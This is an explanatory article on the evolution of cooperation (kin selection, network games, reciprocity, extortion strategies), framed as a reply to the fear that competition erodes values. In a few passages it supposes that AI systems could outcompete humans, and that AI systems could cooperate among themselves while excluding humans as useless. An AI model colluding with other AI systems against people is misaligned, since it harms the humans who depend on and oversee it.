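# Multilevel selection and the evolution of cooperation as a reply to the fear that competition erodes values

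## The claim that competition destroys values, and the reply from cooperation

The evolution of cooperation is a field of biology and social science that studies how behaviour that puts one individual at a disadvantage and benefits another can spread under natural selection. One theory in the field, multilevel selection, holds that selection acts at the same time on individuals within groups and on the groups themselves. In recent years, this research has also drawn interest from people who worry about how technology, especially artificial intelligence, will change the world. Many of them fear that unrestrained competition eliminates whatever people value that does not help them compete. Others answer that competition also produced bodies, families and trading cities, all of which depend on cooperation. The dispute is about when selection favours cooperation and who benefits when it does.

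### The argument of "Meditations on Moloch"

The best-known statement of the fear is *Meditations on Moloch*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2014). The essay takes the name of an ancient god from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and uses it for a process that nobody controls and almost everybody dislikes. Alexander collects fourteen cases, which he calls multipolar traps. In one, the first rats to reach an island have food to spare and make art. They breed until the island holds as many rats as it can feed, and then one sect gives up art to spend more time scrounging. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, and eventually no artists remain. Rats that limited their litters or rationed their food would also lose out to rivals that didn't. In another case, a garment maker would like to pay his workers more but would lose his business to cheaper rivals if he did.

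In each case, several parties compete over one quantity, such as offspring, profit or military strength. One finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value, and those who make the trade displace those who refuse. Once every survivor has made it, nobody has an advantage any longer and the thing they gave up is gone. The process then repeats with another trade. This is the erosion of values, meaning the loss under competition of traits or aims that people care about but that do not help their holder survive or spread.

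Some of the fourteen examples fit the pattern poorly. In four of them (education, science, corporate welfare and the US Congress), competition is too weak to eliminate anyone, and a bad arrangement persists because nobody gains by abandoning it alone. A one-off auction in which bidders overpay for a dollar also does not replace one kind of bidder with another. One kind does replace another among the rats, the garment makers and the cells of a tumour, and the prediction of steady decline depends on cases like these.

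According to Alexander, four restraints have held the process back so far. The first is surplus. While resources are plentiful, people who spend some of them on art or philosophy survive anyway. The second is physical limits. A starved and sleepless worker produces little, so cruelty stops being an advantage at some point, and a sect that wants as many children as possible still has to wait nine months for each. The third is that many modern competitions reward those who satisfy people, since a firm has to please customers and attract workers, and a politician has to win votes. The fourth is coordination, meaning agreements and a way to enforce them. Governments provide it, and so do students who shun cheats. He regards only coordination as a possible long-term solution.

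He expects technology to weaken all four. Machines that need neither food nor sleep remove the physical limits. Agents that can copy themselves quickly will use up any surplus. A firm that runs on machines no longer needs human workers, and people without wages can buy little, so profit depends less on satisfying people. Better propaganda likewise makes winning votes depend less on governing well. Technology may help people coordinate, but coordination works only where the coordinating side holds most of the force, and a superintelligent machine would hold more than everyone else together. He also doesn't think one well-run community could protect itself by walling itself off, because outsiders who had made the trades would outcompete it. He hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values and ends the competition for good. AI researchers still use the name. Language Log's *Moloch's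 bargain* noted that an AI paper of the same title, which drew press attention in October 2025, cites the essay.

### Selection, and why defectors take over

The argument depends on selection in a precise sense. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals vary, variants differ in fitness (the rate at which they survive and reproduce), and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. A population evolves while these conditions hold.

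The last condition is slightly too strong. Godfrey-Smith (2007) pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that it is enough for the trait to be heritable. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on. Counting offspring can also mislead. He imagines two types of organism whose members all split into exactly two, one type after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves the same number of offspring, but the quick type takes over because it doubles daily while the slow type grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day. Fitness is therefore best understood as an expected rate, meaning how fast copies of a variant accumulate or how reliably the variant persists. The variant may be a gene, a strategy, a firm or an AI model.

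The conditions for selection do not require genes. Lewontin observed that cultural inheritance would work just as well, and that the conditions can apply to whole populations instead of individuals. He also denied that selection requires scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. The slower strain keeps growing, but its share of the population steadily falls. Similarly, surplus, the first of the four restraints, can for a while preserve a value that puts its holders at a competitive disadvantage, but it does not stop the value's relative decline.

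To see what selection does to cooperation, biologists and economists usually start from the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives a reward R. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

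T > R > P > S.

Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, because T exceeds R and P exceeds S. Yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators, because R exceeds P. In a common special case, a cooperator gives up c to provide the other player with a benefit b, where b is greater than c, and a defector gives up nothing. Then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

Now take a very large population in which a share x cooperates and the rest defect, and let everyone meet partners at random. The average payoffs of cooperators and defectors are

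π_C = xR + (1 − x)S

π_D = xT + (1 − x)P

and the defectors' advantage is

π_D − π_C = x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S).

Both brackets are positive, so defectors do better at every value of x. If payoff determines fitness and offspring copy their parents' strategy, the share of cooperators changes according to the replicator equation, the standard model of selection among strategies:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D).

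The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so a population that starts with 99% cooperators ends up with none, just like one that starts with 10%. A population stays cooperative only if it has no defectors, and one defecting mutant or immigrant is enough to end cooperation.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the defectors' advantage is 1 at every mix, and the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time. If cooperators start out outnumbering defectors 99 to 1, the two types are equal in number after 4.6 units, and defectors outnumber cooperators 99 to 1 after 9.2. Defectors do better than cooperators throughout this period, but the population's average payoff, x(b − c), falls from 1.98 to 0.02.

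The algebra restates the story of the rats and rests on three assumptions. First, mixing is random, so a cooperator is no likelier than a defector to meet a cooperator, and the same x appears in both payoff lines. Second, each pair plays only once, so no one can respond to a partner's last move (repeated play changes the calculation). Third, there is one population, with no groups inside it that could grow or fail as groups. The result does not cover populations in which these assumptions fail.

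### The fable of the two goddesses

A year after his essay, Alexander (2015) made the opposing case in a short allegory, *The Goddess of Everything Else*. Two goddesses compete over living things. The Goddess of Cancer made the creatures and gives them a single command: "KILL CONSUME MULTIPLY CONQUER." Her rival shows them flowers, friendship, music and science. The creatures long for these things but reply that they can only do what their maker built them to do.

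The rival tells them that they can go on competing, because multiplication itself will lead to her if they pursue it far enough. In the fable, cooperation spreads because cooperators win. Single cells join to form bodies, which reach new islands and far outnumber the cells that stayed in the swamp. Later, animals form packs and hives, and humans found villages. Chieftains who pursue art and learning find that their empires grow and their treasuries fill.

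The Goddess of Cancer strikes back at each stage in two ways. She tempts the parts of a group to defect, which produces tumours in the body, thieves at the common food pile, and later coups and civil wars. She also sets whole groups against each other, first predators against prey, then tribe against tribe, and finally states with missiles. This is an outline of multilevel selection, in which defectors do better within a group, groups that suppress defection do better against other groups, and the contest between groups may itself be bloody.

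In the last scene the goddess tells humans that their nature no longer drives them to multiply and conquer, and they spread across the stars in contentment. Every earlier step brought a net gain in offspring or territory, but this one does not, and the fable gives no competitive reason why beings without the drive to multiply would not lose out to beings that still had it.

### A different reply: competition is too weak

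Another reply to the essay disputes the strength of selection, not its direction. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2019) went through the fourteen cases and found that the world mostly does not behave as they suggest. Poison does not regularly turn up in coffee, almost no cells are cancerous, most military budgets take a reasonable share of the economy, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike.

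His explanation is in *Perfect Competition*, the next essay in the series. Economists call competition perfect when there are many buyers and sellers of an identical product, everyone knows everything about the market, and firms enter and leave at no cost. Price then falls to the cost of production, and no seller can afford anything unprofitable. He grants that such competition would destroy all value except what the competitors compete on. Value still exists, so competition must be imperfect. Systems that use up the resources they need for the future also tend to collapse when a new shock arrives, and others replace them.

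In *Imperfect Competition*, Zvi (2019) reports identical packages of butter at $3.19, $3.79 and roughly $4.49 in three supermarkets a few blocks apart. At a farmers' market, which a Google search had given him as a model of perfect competition, shoppers pay more than at the supermarket out of loyalty or curiosity, and farmers grow the tomatoes they like even when another crop would earn more. This inefficiency leaves people room to act on what they value. In a comment on the essay, Brendan Long objected that this confuses value with monopoly profit, because when competition cuts the seller's margin, the food still exists and the buyer gets it for less. The objection has force for ordinary markets, but less for the case that worries Alexander, where the competitors are the people whose lives are at stake.

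Zvi limits his claim to the present. He concedes that getting by from day to day "won't cut it against an AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or any other very strong optimising process. In *Perfect Competition* he adds that the shocks that now break up bad systems might cease in a static future with advanced technology. He calls this a huge problem and sets it aside.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* makes a third argument. It argues that people are not wholly selfish, that most real dilemmas are repeated, and that humans, unlike evolution, can look ahead. When demand shrank, makers of cathode-ray tubes formed a cartel and scaled down production together instead of competing until only one firm was left. They saw where competition was leading and agreed to change its terms, so their cooperation came from foresight rather than selection.

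If values survive only because competition is slack, anything that tightens competition endangers them, and AI may well tighten it. The reply from cooperation differs in holding that cooperators win by competing better. If that is right, tighter competition need not hurt them and might even help, provided that it falls more heavily on groups than on the individuals inside them.

### The optimistic reply in five premises

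Stated as an argument, the reply from cooperation (the optimistic reply, for short) needs five premises:

1. Cooperators can outcompete defectors under known conditions.
2. Competition between groups rewards groups that hold defection down.
3. This has happened repeatedly, in the history of life and in human history.
4. The conditions hold, or will hold, among AI systems and the institutions that use them.
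5. The cooperation that selection favours there includes humans and preserves what they value.

The first premise is a reply to the algebra of random mixing, and mathematics can largely settle it by showing what has to change before cooperators gain. The second concerns a force that the simple model leaves out. Lewontin describes an example in the mould *Aspergillus*. A mutant particle in its cells suppresses the normal particle, so selection among particles favours the mutant. But a mould that carries only the mutant dies, so selection among organisms favours the normal type, and each pressure limits the other. The third premise is about what has happened, which biologists, anthropologists and historians have to establish.

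The last two premises extend the argument from the past to the future, and either can fail without the other. Even if cooperation built every animal and every state, it might not develop among machines that copy, edit and replace one another under conditions unlike those of cells or tribes. Or it might develop among them but leave people out. A population of AI systems that dealt honestly with each other, punished cheats and shared the gains would satisfy the first four premises, but it could still treat humans the way a healthy body treats bacteria it has no use for.

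## Kin selection and assortment

Defectors win in the simple model because everyone meets partners at random. If cooperators are more likely than defectors to meet cooperators, more of the help they give goes to other cooperators, and cooperators can win instead. Biologists call this bias assortment and measure it with a number r, which is 0 under random mixing and 1 when individuals meet only their own type.

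### Hamilton's rule

Suppose that with probability r an individual's partner is certain to be of its own type, and that with probability 1 − r the partner comes at random from a population in which a share x cooperates. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x. A defector can meet one only through the random draw, with probability (1 − r)x. If a cooperator pays c to give its partner b, the average payoffs are

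π_C = b[r + (1 − r)x] − c

π_D = b(1 − r)x

and the cooperators' advantage is

π_C − π_D = rb − c.

Cooperation therefore spreads when rb > c, a condition called Hamilton's rule after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. When r is 0, cooperators always trail by c, as in the earlier result.

For full siblings r is 1/2, because a gene in one of them has an even chance of being in the other through a shared parent. If b = 3 and c = 1 again, and only 1% of the population cooperates, a cooperator's sibling cooperates 50.5% of the time, so cooperators average 3 × 0.505 − 1 = 0.515. A defector's sibling cooperates 0.5% of the time, so defectors average 0.015. The gap is 0.5 whatever the mix. Cooperators go from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100 in about 18 units of time, twice as long as defectors needed to take over under random mixing, and the average payoff climbs from 0.02 to 1.98. Between half-siblings, with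 r = 1/4, cooperation spreads only if b exceeds 4, so it dies out at b = 3.

The share of cooperators, x, drops out of the formula because benefits and costs are additive. If two cooperators together produce more than the sum of their separate contributions, cooperators do better relative to defectors as x rises, and cooperation may spread only once it is common.

Hamilton (1964) reached the rule in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* by counting the effects that a gene's carrier has on its neighbours, rather than the help it receives. He took the offspring an individual would have had without any help or harm from its neighbours, then added the effects of its own behaviour on each neighbour's reproduction, weighted by relatedness. The weight is 1 for a clone, 1/2 for a sibling, 1/4 for a half-sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin. He called this total "inclusive fitness". In a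 species whose genes strictly determined its behaviour, he wrote, nobody would die to save one other individual, but everybody would do so to save more than two brothers or eight first cousins. Most real cases are less dramatic, such as a bird's alarm call, which slightly increases the caller's risk but helps a neighbour that had not seen the predator much more than it harms the caller.

### What r measures

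The derivation defines r without reference to ancestry, as the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the probability that a defector meets one. In statistical terms, r is the regression of the partner's type on one's own.

In 1964 Hamilton calculated relatedness, r, from pedigrees as the expected fraction of genes that two individuals share by descent. By 1975 he had broadened the idea, describing kinship as "just one way of getting positive regression of genotype in the recipient" and treating that regression as what altruism needs. The blog post *Hamilton on group/kin selection* (2011) reproduces the passage. He presented inclusive fitness as more general than kin selection, group selection or reciprocal altruism, though biologists still dispute whether kin selection and group selection are the same process described in two ways.

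Relatedness (r) measures genetic sharing above chance, so it does not rise when a gene is common. *Sperm Sociality*, an article on cooperation among sperm, uses the example of two equally common gene variants. Two strangers match half the time. Sisters match three quarters of the time, because they have a 1/2 chance of sharing a copy by descent and otherwise match half the time by luck. The excess over strangers is 1/4 out of a possible 1/2, so r is still 1/2. Dawkins (1979) listed twelve misunderstandings of kin selection, including the belief that members of a species should all be altruistic to one another because they share most of their genes. If 99% of a population carries a gene for helping, a randomly chosen stranger almost certainly carries it. But non-carriers meet just as many helpers, so helping strangers gives carriers no advantage over them.

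### Families and neighbourhoods

The family is the most common source of assortment, and animals often use crude cues to recognise their relatives. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, Hamilton (1964) drew on field studies of seabirds. Herring gulls accept strange chicks for two or three days after hatching but drive them away by the end of the first week, about when chicks begin to wander between nests. Sooty terns, which also nest on the ground, learn to recognise their young within four days. Noddies nest in trees, where chicks cannot wander between nests, and never learn to tell their own chicks from others.

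Relatedness alone predicts behaviour less well than Hamilton's rule might suggest. In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs, so all of one father's sperm are identical and full sisters have a relatedness (r) of 3/4. A female's relatedness to her own daughter is 1/2. Hamilton proposed that this difference made it easier for workers to evolve, because a female would gain more by raising a sister than a daughter. But by his own figures, relatedness to a brother is only 1/4, so a worker that raises equal numbers of brothers and sisters averages 1/2, the same as with her own young. A honeybee queen also mates with about eight males, which by his formula lowers r between her daughters to roughly 0.31. These daughters still work for the colony, so the explanation must also include how much a worker can add to the colony (b) and how little she gives up by not breeding (c).

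Clones have the highest relatedness. Hamilton pointed to *Volvox*, a green alga whose colonies of some 10,000 cells grow from one cell in about fourteen divisions, leaving little time for mutations to make the cells differ. Copies of one AI model would also be near-perfect relatives by this measure. Yet free-living clones compete hard. One of Hamilton's explanations is that a new selfish mutant has no relatives at the gene in question, because everyone around it still carries the old version, so the mutant gains at once. A new gene for helping is slightly delayed for the same reason, since relatives do not carry it until it has passed through a few generations.

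Assortment does not require individuals to recognise their kin. Where offspring settle near their birthplace, neighbours tend to be relatives, so an individual that helps whoever is nearby helps its kin more often than it would by chance. Hamilton called such populations viscous and expected helping to be most common in the most viscous species, but this prediction proved problematic.

### Green beards

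In principle, a gene could cause its carriers to help other carriers without relying on kinship or location to identify them. Hamilton imagined a cluster of genes that produces a visible feature, the ability to perceive that feature in others, and kinder treatment of those who have it. Dawkins later used a green beard as the example feature, which gave the idea its name. According to *Selfish genetic elements*, a review of genes that spread at the expense of others, the thought experiment was meant to show that relatedness matters at the gene behind the behaviour, not across the rest of the genome.

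Biologists have since found several candidate green-beard genes. In fission yeast, the gene *gsf2* produces a cell-surface protein, and cells with the protein stick to one another, forming clumps that protect them from stress. The experiment in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* used strains that were otherwise essentially identical, so overall kinship could not explain which cells stuck together.

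Green beards are vulnerable to mimics. A mutant that grows the beard but gives no help receives b as often as any other bearded individual and never incurs c, so it does better than the honest carriers by c in every encounter. As it spreads, the beard becomes a less reliable sign that its owner will help. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* describes two ways such a "falsebeard" can arise. Mutation can disable the helping and leave the marker, or recombination can separate the genes for the two. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* explains that biologists therefore expect green beards to be rare, lasting only where the signal and the help both come from a single gene or a few very tightly linked ones.

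Cheats can exploit even a real green beard. When food runs out, amoebae of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* gather into a fruiting body, in which some cells die to form a stalk and the rest become spores. In *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024) mixed ordinary cells with mutants. Mutants in which the recognition gene *tgrB1* was permanently active became stalk, and the ordinary cells made more spores. Mutants that lacked the gene made more spores themselves, and more of the ordinary cells became stalk. In the yeast, too, cells without the sticky protein lowered the fitness of cells that made it when the two grew together.

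### Networks

Fixed social ties can also produce assortment without relatives or markers. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues placed individuals at the points of a network and let each interact only with those to whom it had a direct link. A cooperator pays c for every neighbour, and each neighbour receives b. The number of neighbours is k, or the average number if individuals differ. In each round one individual, chosen at random, dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the gap with a copy of themselves, with chances proportional to their fitness. Ohtsuki and colleagues then asked whether a single cooperator in a population of N has a better chance of taking over than 1/N, the chance it would have if its behaviour made no difference. It does when

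b/c > k.

When a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place next to them both, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours, because copies settle next to their originals. It therefore receives b more in help but loses c by helping each of its k neighbours, so its net advantage is b − ck. The derivation assumes that the game has only a small effect on fitness and that the population is much larger than k. Simulations with 100 and 500 individuals agreed well with the formula, though they suggested that the condition b > ck is necessary but not quite sufficient.

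The result depends heavily on how individuals replace one another. If a randomly chosen individual instead reconsiders its strategy, and either keeps it or copies a neighbour in proportion to fitness, b/c must exceed k + 2 for cooperation to succeed. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators on a ring, with two neighbours each, succeed when replacement follows a death but fail under imitation. On a square grid, with four neighbours each, they fail under both rules. If an individual first reproduces in proportion to fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, cooperation never gains, however large b is. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) proved in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that, under weak selection, this holds for every starting arrangement on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

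Ohtsuki and colleagues noted that their rule resembles Hamilton's rule, b/c > 1/r, with 1/k in place of r. A person with a hundred equally close contacts would have to confer benefits more than a hundred times their cost. But few people's ties are equally strong, and *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) replaces the number of contacts with an "effective degree" for networks whose links differ in weight. Some biologists deny that network structure is a separate cause. Kay, Keller and Lehmann surveyed published models and concluded that population structure favours altruism only where it creates enough relatedness to satisfy Hamilton's rule, according to *How does altruism evolve?*, a post on the blog *Why Evolution Is True*.

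### Competition between relatives

The main limit on all this is that individuals who stay together also compete with one another. Hamilton saw part of the problem in 1964, when he noted that selection slows if each local group has a fixed amount of reproduction to share. In 1971 he went further and described some populations with little long-distance migration as "rather hostile to altruism", a remark that Taylor (1992) quotes. In *Altruism in viscous populations*, also published in 1992, Taylor calculated how large the effect is.

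In his model, N females breed on each patch of land. An altruist pays c to produce a total benefit b, which all N females share equally, including herself. The females then have offspring and die. Each daughter stays on the patch with probability s or leaves for a distant one, and all the daughters on a patch compete for its N breeding places. In the simplest version, with asexual reproduction, let R be an altruist's average relatedness to the young born on her patch, her own included. Her act has three effects on the spread of her genes. She loses c offspring of her own, with relatedness 1. The patch gains b offspring, with relatedness R. And of the b − c extra young, a fraction s stay and push out as many competitors, of whom a fraction s were also born there. The total is

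W = −c + bR − s²(b − c)R.

R itself depends on how many young stay. Two offspring from the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/N. Otherwise their mothers were both born there with probability s², and are then related by R in their turn. This gives

R = 1/N + [(N − 1)/N]s²R.

When Taylor put this value into the first equation, s cancelled, and altruism spread only if b/N > c. Since b/N is the altruist's own share of the benefit, she has to get back more than she gives up, so her helping is not altruism.

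Suppose ten females share a patch and 90% of daughters stay. R is then about 0.37, higher than between half-siblings. For an act with b = 5 and c = 1, the benefit weighted by relatedness is 5 × 0.37, or about 1.85, but the extra young displace relatives worth about 1.20. Subtracting that and the cost of 1 gives W = −0.35. The act breaks even only at b = 10, when the altruist's own tenth of the benefit equals her cost. The threshold would still be 10 if only 10% of daughters stayed, because staying at home raises both relatedness and competition, and the two effects cancel.

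The cancellation depends on timing. Taylor found that altruism can spread if the young help one another just before they disperse, because the recipients then carry the benefit away and compete with strangers. Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011) argue in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited* that the cancellation is not exact even in a model of this type. The cancellation is also consistent with Hamilton's rule. Queller showed in *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) that the rule still gives the right answer if r compares the recipient with its local competitors instead of the whole species.

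Competition also helps explain why the network result changes with the rule of replacement. When neighbours compete for a dead individual's place, a cooperator's rivals are mostly two steps away, where its help does not reach them. When an individual reproduces first and its offspring replaces a neighbour, a cooperator at the border competes with the defector next to it. The cooperator's extra cooperating neighbour then gives it no advantage, because the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both receive the same amount of help, but only the cooperator loses fitness by giving it.

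Biologists tested the idea in fig wasps. In many species the males have no wings. They hatch inside a fig, mate there and die, and the winged females fly off. Males of some species have huge mandibles and tear one another apart, while others barely fight. Hamilton had predicted less violence where few mothers lay eggs in each fig, because the rivals would then mostly be brothers. West and colleagues compared 25 species from Malaysia, opening figs after the females had left and scoring each male's injuries from 0 to 8, where 8 was a severed head. They estimated relatedness from the sex ratio, since broods contain a larger share of females when fewer mothers use a fig. They also corrected for the wasps' family tree, so that closely related species did not count as independent evidence. They found no significant relation between injuries and relatedness. Injuries were milder in species with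 more females per fig, where any single mating mattered less.

A male who spares his brother gains little if the brother then takes a mating from another brother. West and colleagues expressed this as b = B − a(B − c), where B is the benefit before competition, c is the cost of helping, and a is the share of competition that is local. When a = 0, Hamilton's rule applies in its usual form. When a = 1, as in a fig, b shrinks to c and altruism would need a relatedness (r) above 1, which is impossible. For siblings with B = 3 and c = 1, helping pays only if less than half of the competition is local. The test on wasps was indirect, because West and colleagues inferred relatedness from sex ratios. It could also have missed a weak effect, because the correction left only 16 independent comparisons. Other animals do not always behave like the wasps. *Male–male aggression peaks at intermediate relatedness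 in a social spider mite* addresses the same question and reports the pattern stated in its title.

### Who receives the help

The first premise of the optimistic reply, that cooperators can outcompete defectors under known conditions, therefore holds when rb exceeds c, where b is the benefit that remains after local competition. The same condition determines whom cooperators help. If a recipient is no more likely than average to carry the trait, r is 0 and the helper loses c, so assortment would not lead selection to favour helping a stranger even if the stranger gained a thousand times what the helper loses.

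Hamilton applied the same arithmetic to harm. By his reasoning, an individual should take resources from a sibling whenever it can use at least half of what it takes. The threshold falls to an eighth for a first cousin, and any gain is enough for an unrelated individual. He also expected that individuals able to recognise carriers of their own genes would direct robbery and fighting at everybody else. Bacteria may come close to this. *Considering internal conflict in the face of natural product biosynthesis* applies the green-beard idea to *Streptomyces*, soil bacteria in which the genes for an antibiotic often sit beside genes for resistance to it. Cells with the whole cluster survive the antibiotic, which can kill neighbours that lack the resistance.

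## Reciprocity, reputation and punishment

Unrelated people trade favours all the time, which relatedness can't explain. If two of them expect to meet again, each can make future help depend on whether the other helps now, so defecting can mean losing that help. The simple model left this out because each pair played only once.

### The repeated game

The best-known strategy for repeated play is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever its partner did in the round before. Suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability w, so that an encounter lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, and each collects

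R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

A constant defector who meets tit-for-tat gets T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + wP/(1 − w). A defector that appears in a population of tit-for-tat players therefore does no better than they do when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A cleverer invader alternates between defecting and cooperating. It gets T, then S when tit-for-tat retaliates, then T again, for a total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Tit-for-tat resists it when

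w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Together, these conditions also prevent every other strategy from invading. Tit-for-tat responds only to its partner's last move, so the partner faces only two situations, and at least one best reply always responds to a given situation with the same move. The only candidates are therefore constant cooperation, constant defection and alternation. Hamilton and the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the result in 1981. With the payoffs Axelrod used (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the thresholds for w, the chance of another meeting, are 1/2 and 2/3, so encounters must last at least three rounds on average. In the game with benefit b and cost c, both thresholds become c/b, so the condition is wb ≥ c. This is Hamilton's rule with w in place of relatedness.

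Tit-for-tat can resist invasion by defectors more easily than it can invade a population of them. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors gets S in the first round of each encounter and P afterwards, while the defectors get P throughout from one another, so it trails by P − S and has nobody to cooperate with. It can overcome this disadvantage if tit-for-tat players cluster. With w = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player earns 30 from an encounter with its own kind and 9 from one with a defector, and two defectors earn 10 each. If a fraction k of its encounters are with its own kind, it does better than the defectors when 30k + 9(1 − k) > 10, which means k above 1/21, or just under 5%. Relatives who live near one another could provide that much clustering. Without clustering, selection favours tit-for-tat only if it already makes up more than 1/17 of the population, about 6%, and eliminates it below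 that share.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, Axelrod invited experts on the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs to play it. He received fourteen, from economists, psychologists, mathematicians, sociologists and political scientists, and added one that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Tit-for-tat, which the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport had submitted, won with an average of 504 points a game, where unbroken cooperation would have earned 600. The top eight programs were the only ones that never defected first.

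Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. Games ended at random so that nobody could plan a defection for the last round. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod then simulated selection by giving each program a share of the next generation in proportion to its score, and tit-for-tat became the most common. The most successful program that defected first did well for a while by exploiting weak entries, but declined once those had died out.

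Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner within a game. It won Axelrod's tournaments because it scored well with many different partners, so its victory depended on which programs it played. Axelrod calculated that a more lenient program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament, but when someone entered it in the second, it came 24th.

### Mistakes and drift

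The programs in the tournaments carried out their moves without error. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first answers the retaliation, and they take turns defecting until another accident either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting. However rare the accidents are, in the long run the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection, and half with one player cooperating and the other defecting. With Axelrod's payoffs, each player's average payoff per round falls from 3 to 2.25.

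Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied two remedies in the early 1990s. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after a defection, which breaks the cycle of retaliation. Forgiving too often invites exploitation, and with Axelrod's payoffs the limit is one time in three. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after T or R and changes it after P or S. If one of two players using this strategy defects by accident, it defects again because it got T, and the other switches to defection because it got S. Both then get P and return to cooperation. The strategy's weakness is that it cooperates with a constant defector every second round. The defector averages (T + P)/2, which with Axelrod's payoffs is 3, the same as mutual cooperation gives.

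Even without mistakes, cooperation can break down, though more slowly. In a population of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators do just as well, so they can become common by chance, and they have no defence when defectors arrive. A repeated game therefore rarely has one strategy that can last indefinitely. In the simulations in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) found that populations moved to cooperation or to defection depending on the mutation rate, how fast individuals replaced one another and how well they remembered past play.

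### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson surprised the field by describing strategies that let one player fix the relation between both players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. With b = 3 and c = 1, for example, an extortioner can keep its average payoff at exactly twice its partner's by cooperating 80% of the time after mutual cooperation, 50% after defecting alone, 30% after its partner defected alone, and never after mutual defection. If the partner always defects, both average 0. If the partner always cooperates, it earns 1.14 a round and the extortioner earns 2.29, more than the 2 that each would get from mutual cooperation. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that constant cooperation is still the partner's best reply.

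Selection mostly does not favour extortion, which would be bad news for the optimistic reply if it did. When two extortioners meet, each would have to score twice as much as the other, which is possible only if both score 0. As extortioners spread, they meet each other more often and so do worse. Extortion can succeed in very small populations because, in a population of two, a player only has to beat its partner. Extortion may also help cooperation get started. Among defectors, extortioners score the same as defectors do, so they can drift into the population and end the dominance of defection, according to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012).

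Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified generous counterparts to extortion strategies that do well under selection. An extortioner takes the larger share of any gain above mutual defection, whereas a generous player takes the larger share of any loss relative to mutual cooperation. One such generous player always cooperates after mutual cooperation, 90% of the time after it defected alone, 30% after its partner defected alone and 20% after mutual defection. Against a constant defector, it averages −0.22 and the defector averages 0.67. The defector outscores it, but earns only a third of the 2 that each player earns when two generous players meet.

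Let χ be the partner's shortfall from full cooperation divided by the generous player's own, here 1.33/2.22 = 0.6. Stewart and Plotkin proved that, when the game has only a small effect on fitness, selection cannot favour any mutant over such a strategy in a population of N if

χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1)

and χ is below 1. The strategy in the example qualifies once the population has eight members. Tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift all fail to qualify. In simulations that allowed any strategy with a memory of one round, populations spent more than a hundred times longer near the robust generous strategies than chance would predict, except when they were very small.

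People may react to extortion differently from simulated players. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which people cooperated with extortionate strategies only half as often as with generous ones, so generous strategies earned higher payoffs. The 2015 paper itself concluded the opposite, as its title shows.

The case for generosity also assumes that b and c stay fixed. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) let the payoffs evolve along with the strategies. They started populations of 100 at b = 3 and c = 1, and each extra unit of cost added 1.25 to the benefit. Once cooperators are common, mutants that exchange larger favours do better. At c = 5, b is 8 and mutual cooperation yields 3 instead of 2. But the ratio b/c has dropped from 3 to 1.6, so fewer strategies can resist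 defectors. In the simulations, defection took over while the potential reward for cooperating kept growing, and the average payoff often fell.

The outcome depends on how costs and benefits are linked. Cooperation survived when mutations raised the benefit at no extra cost, and it became more common when costs rose faster than benefits. In a version where the victim of a defection could recover part of the loss, the game changed and players came to take turns cooperating. The collapse is still a problem for the first premise of the optimistic reply, because the cooperators cause it themselves. Each step towards larger favours benefits those who take it, but together the steps destroy the conditions that had kept defectors out.

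### Reputation

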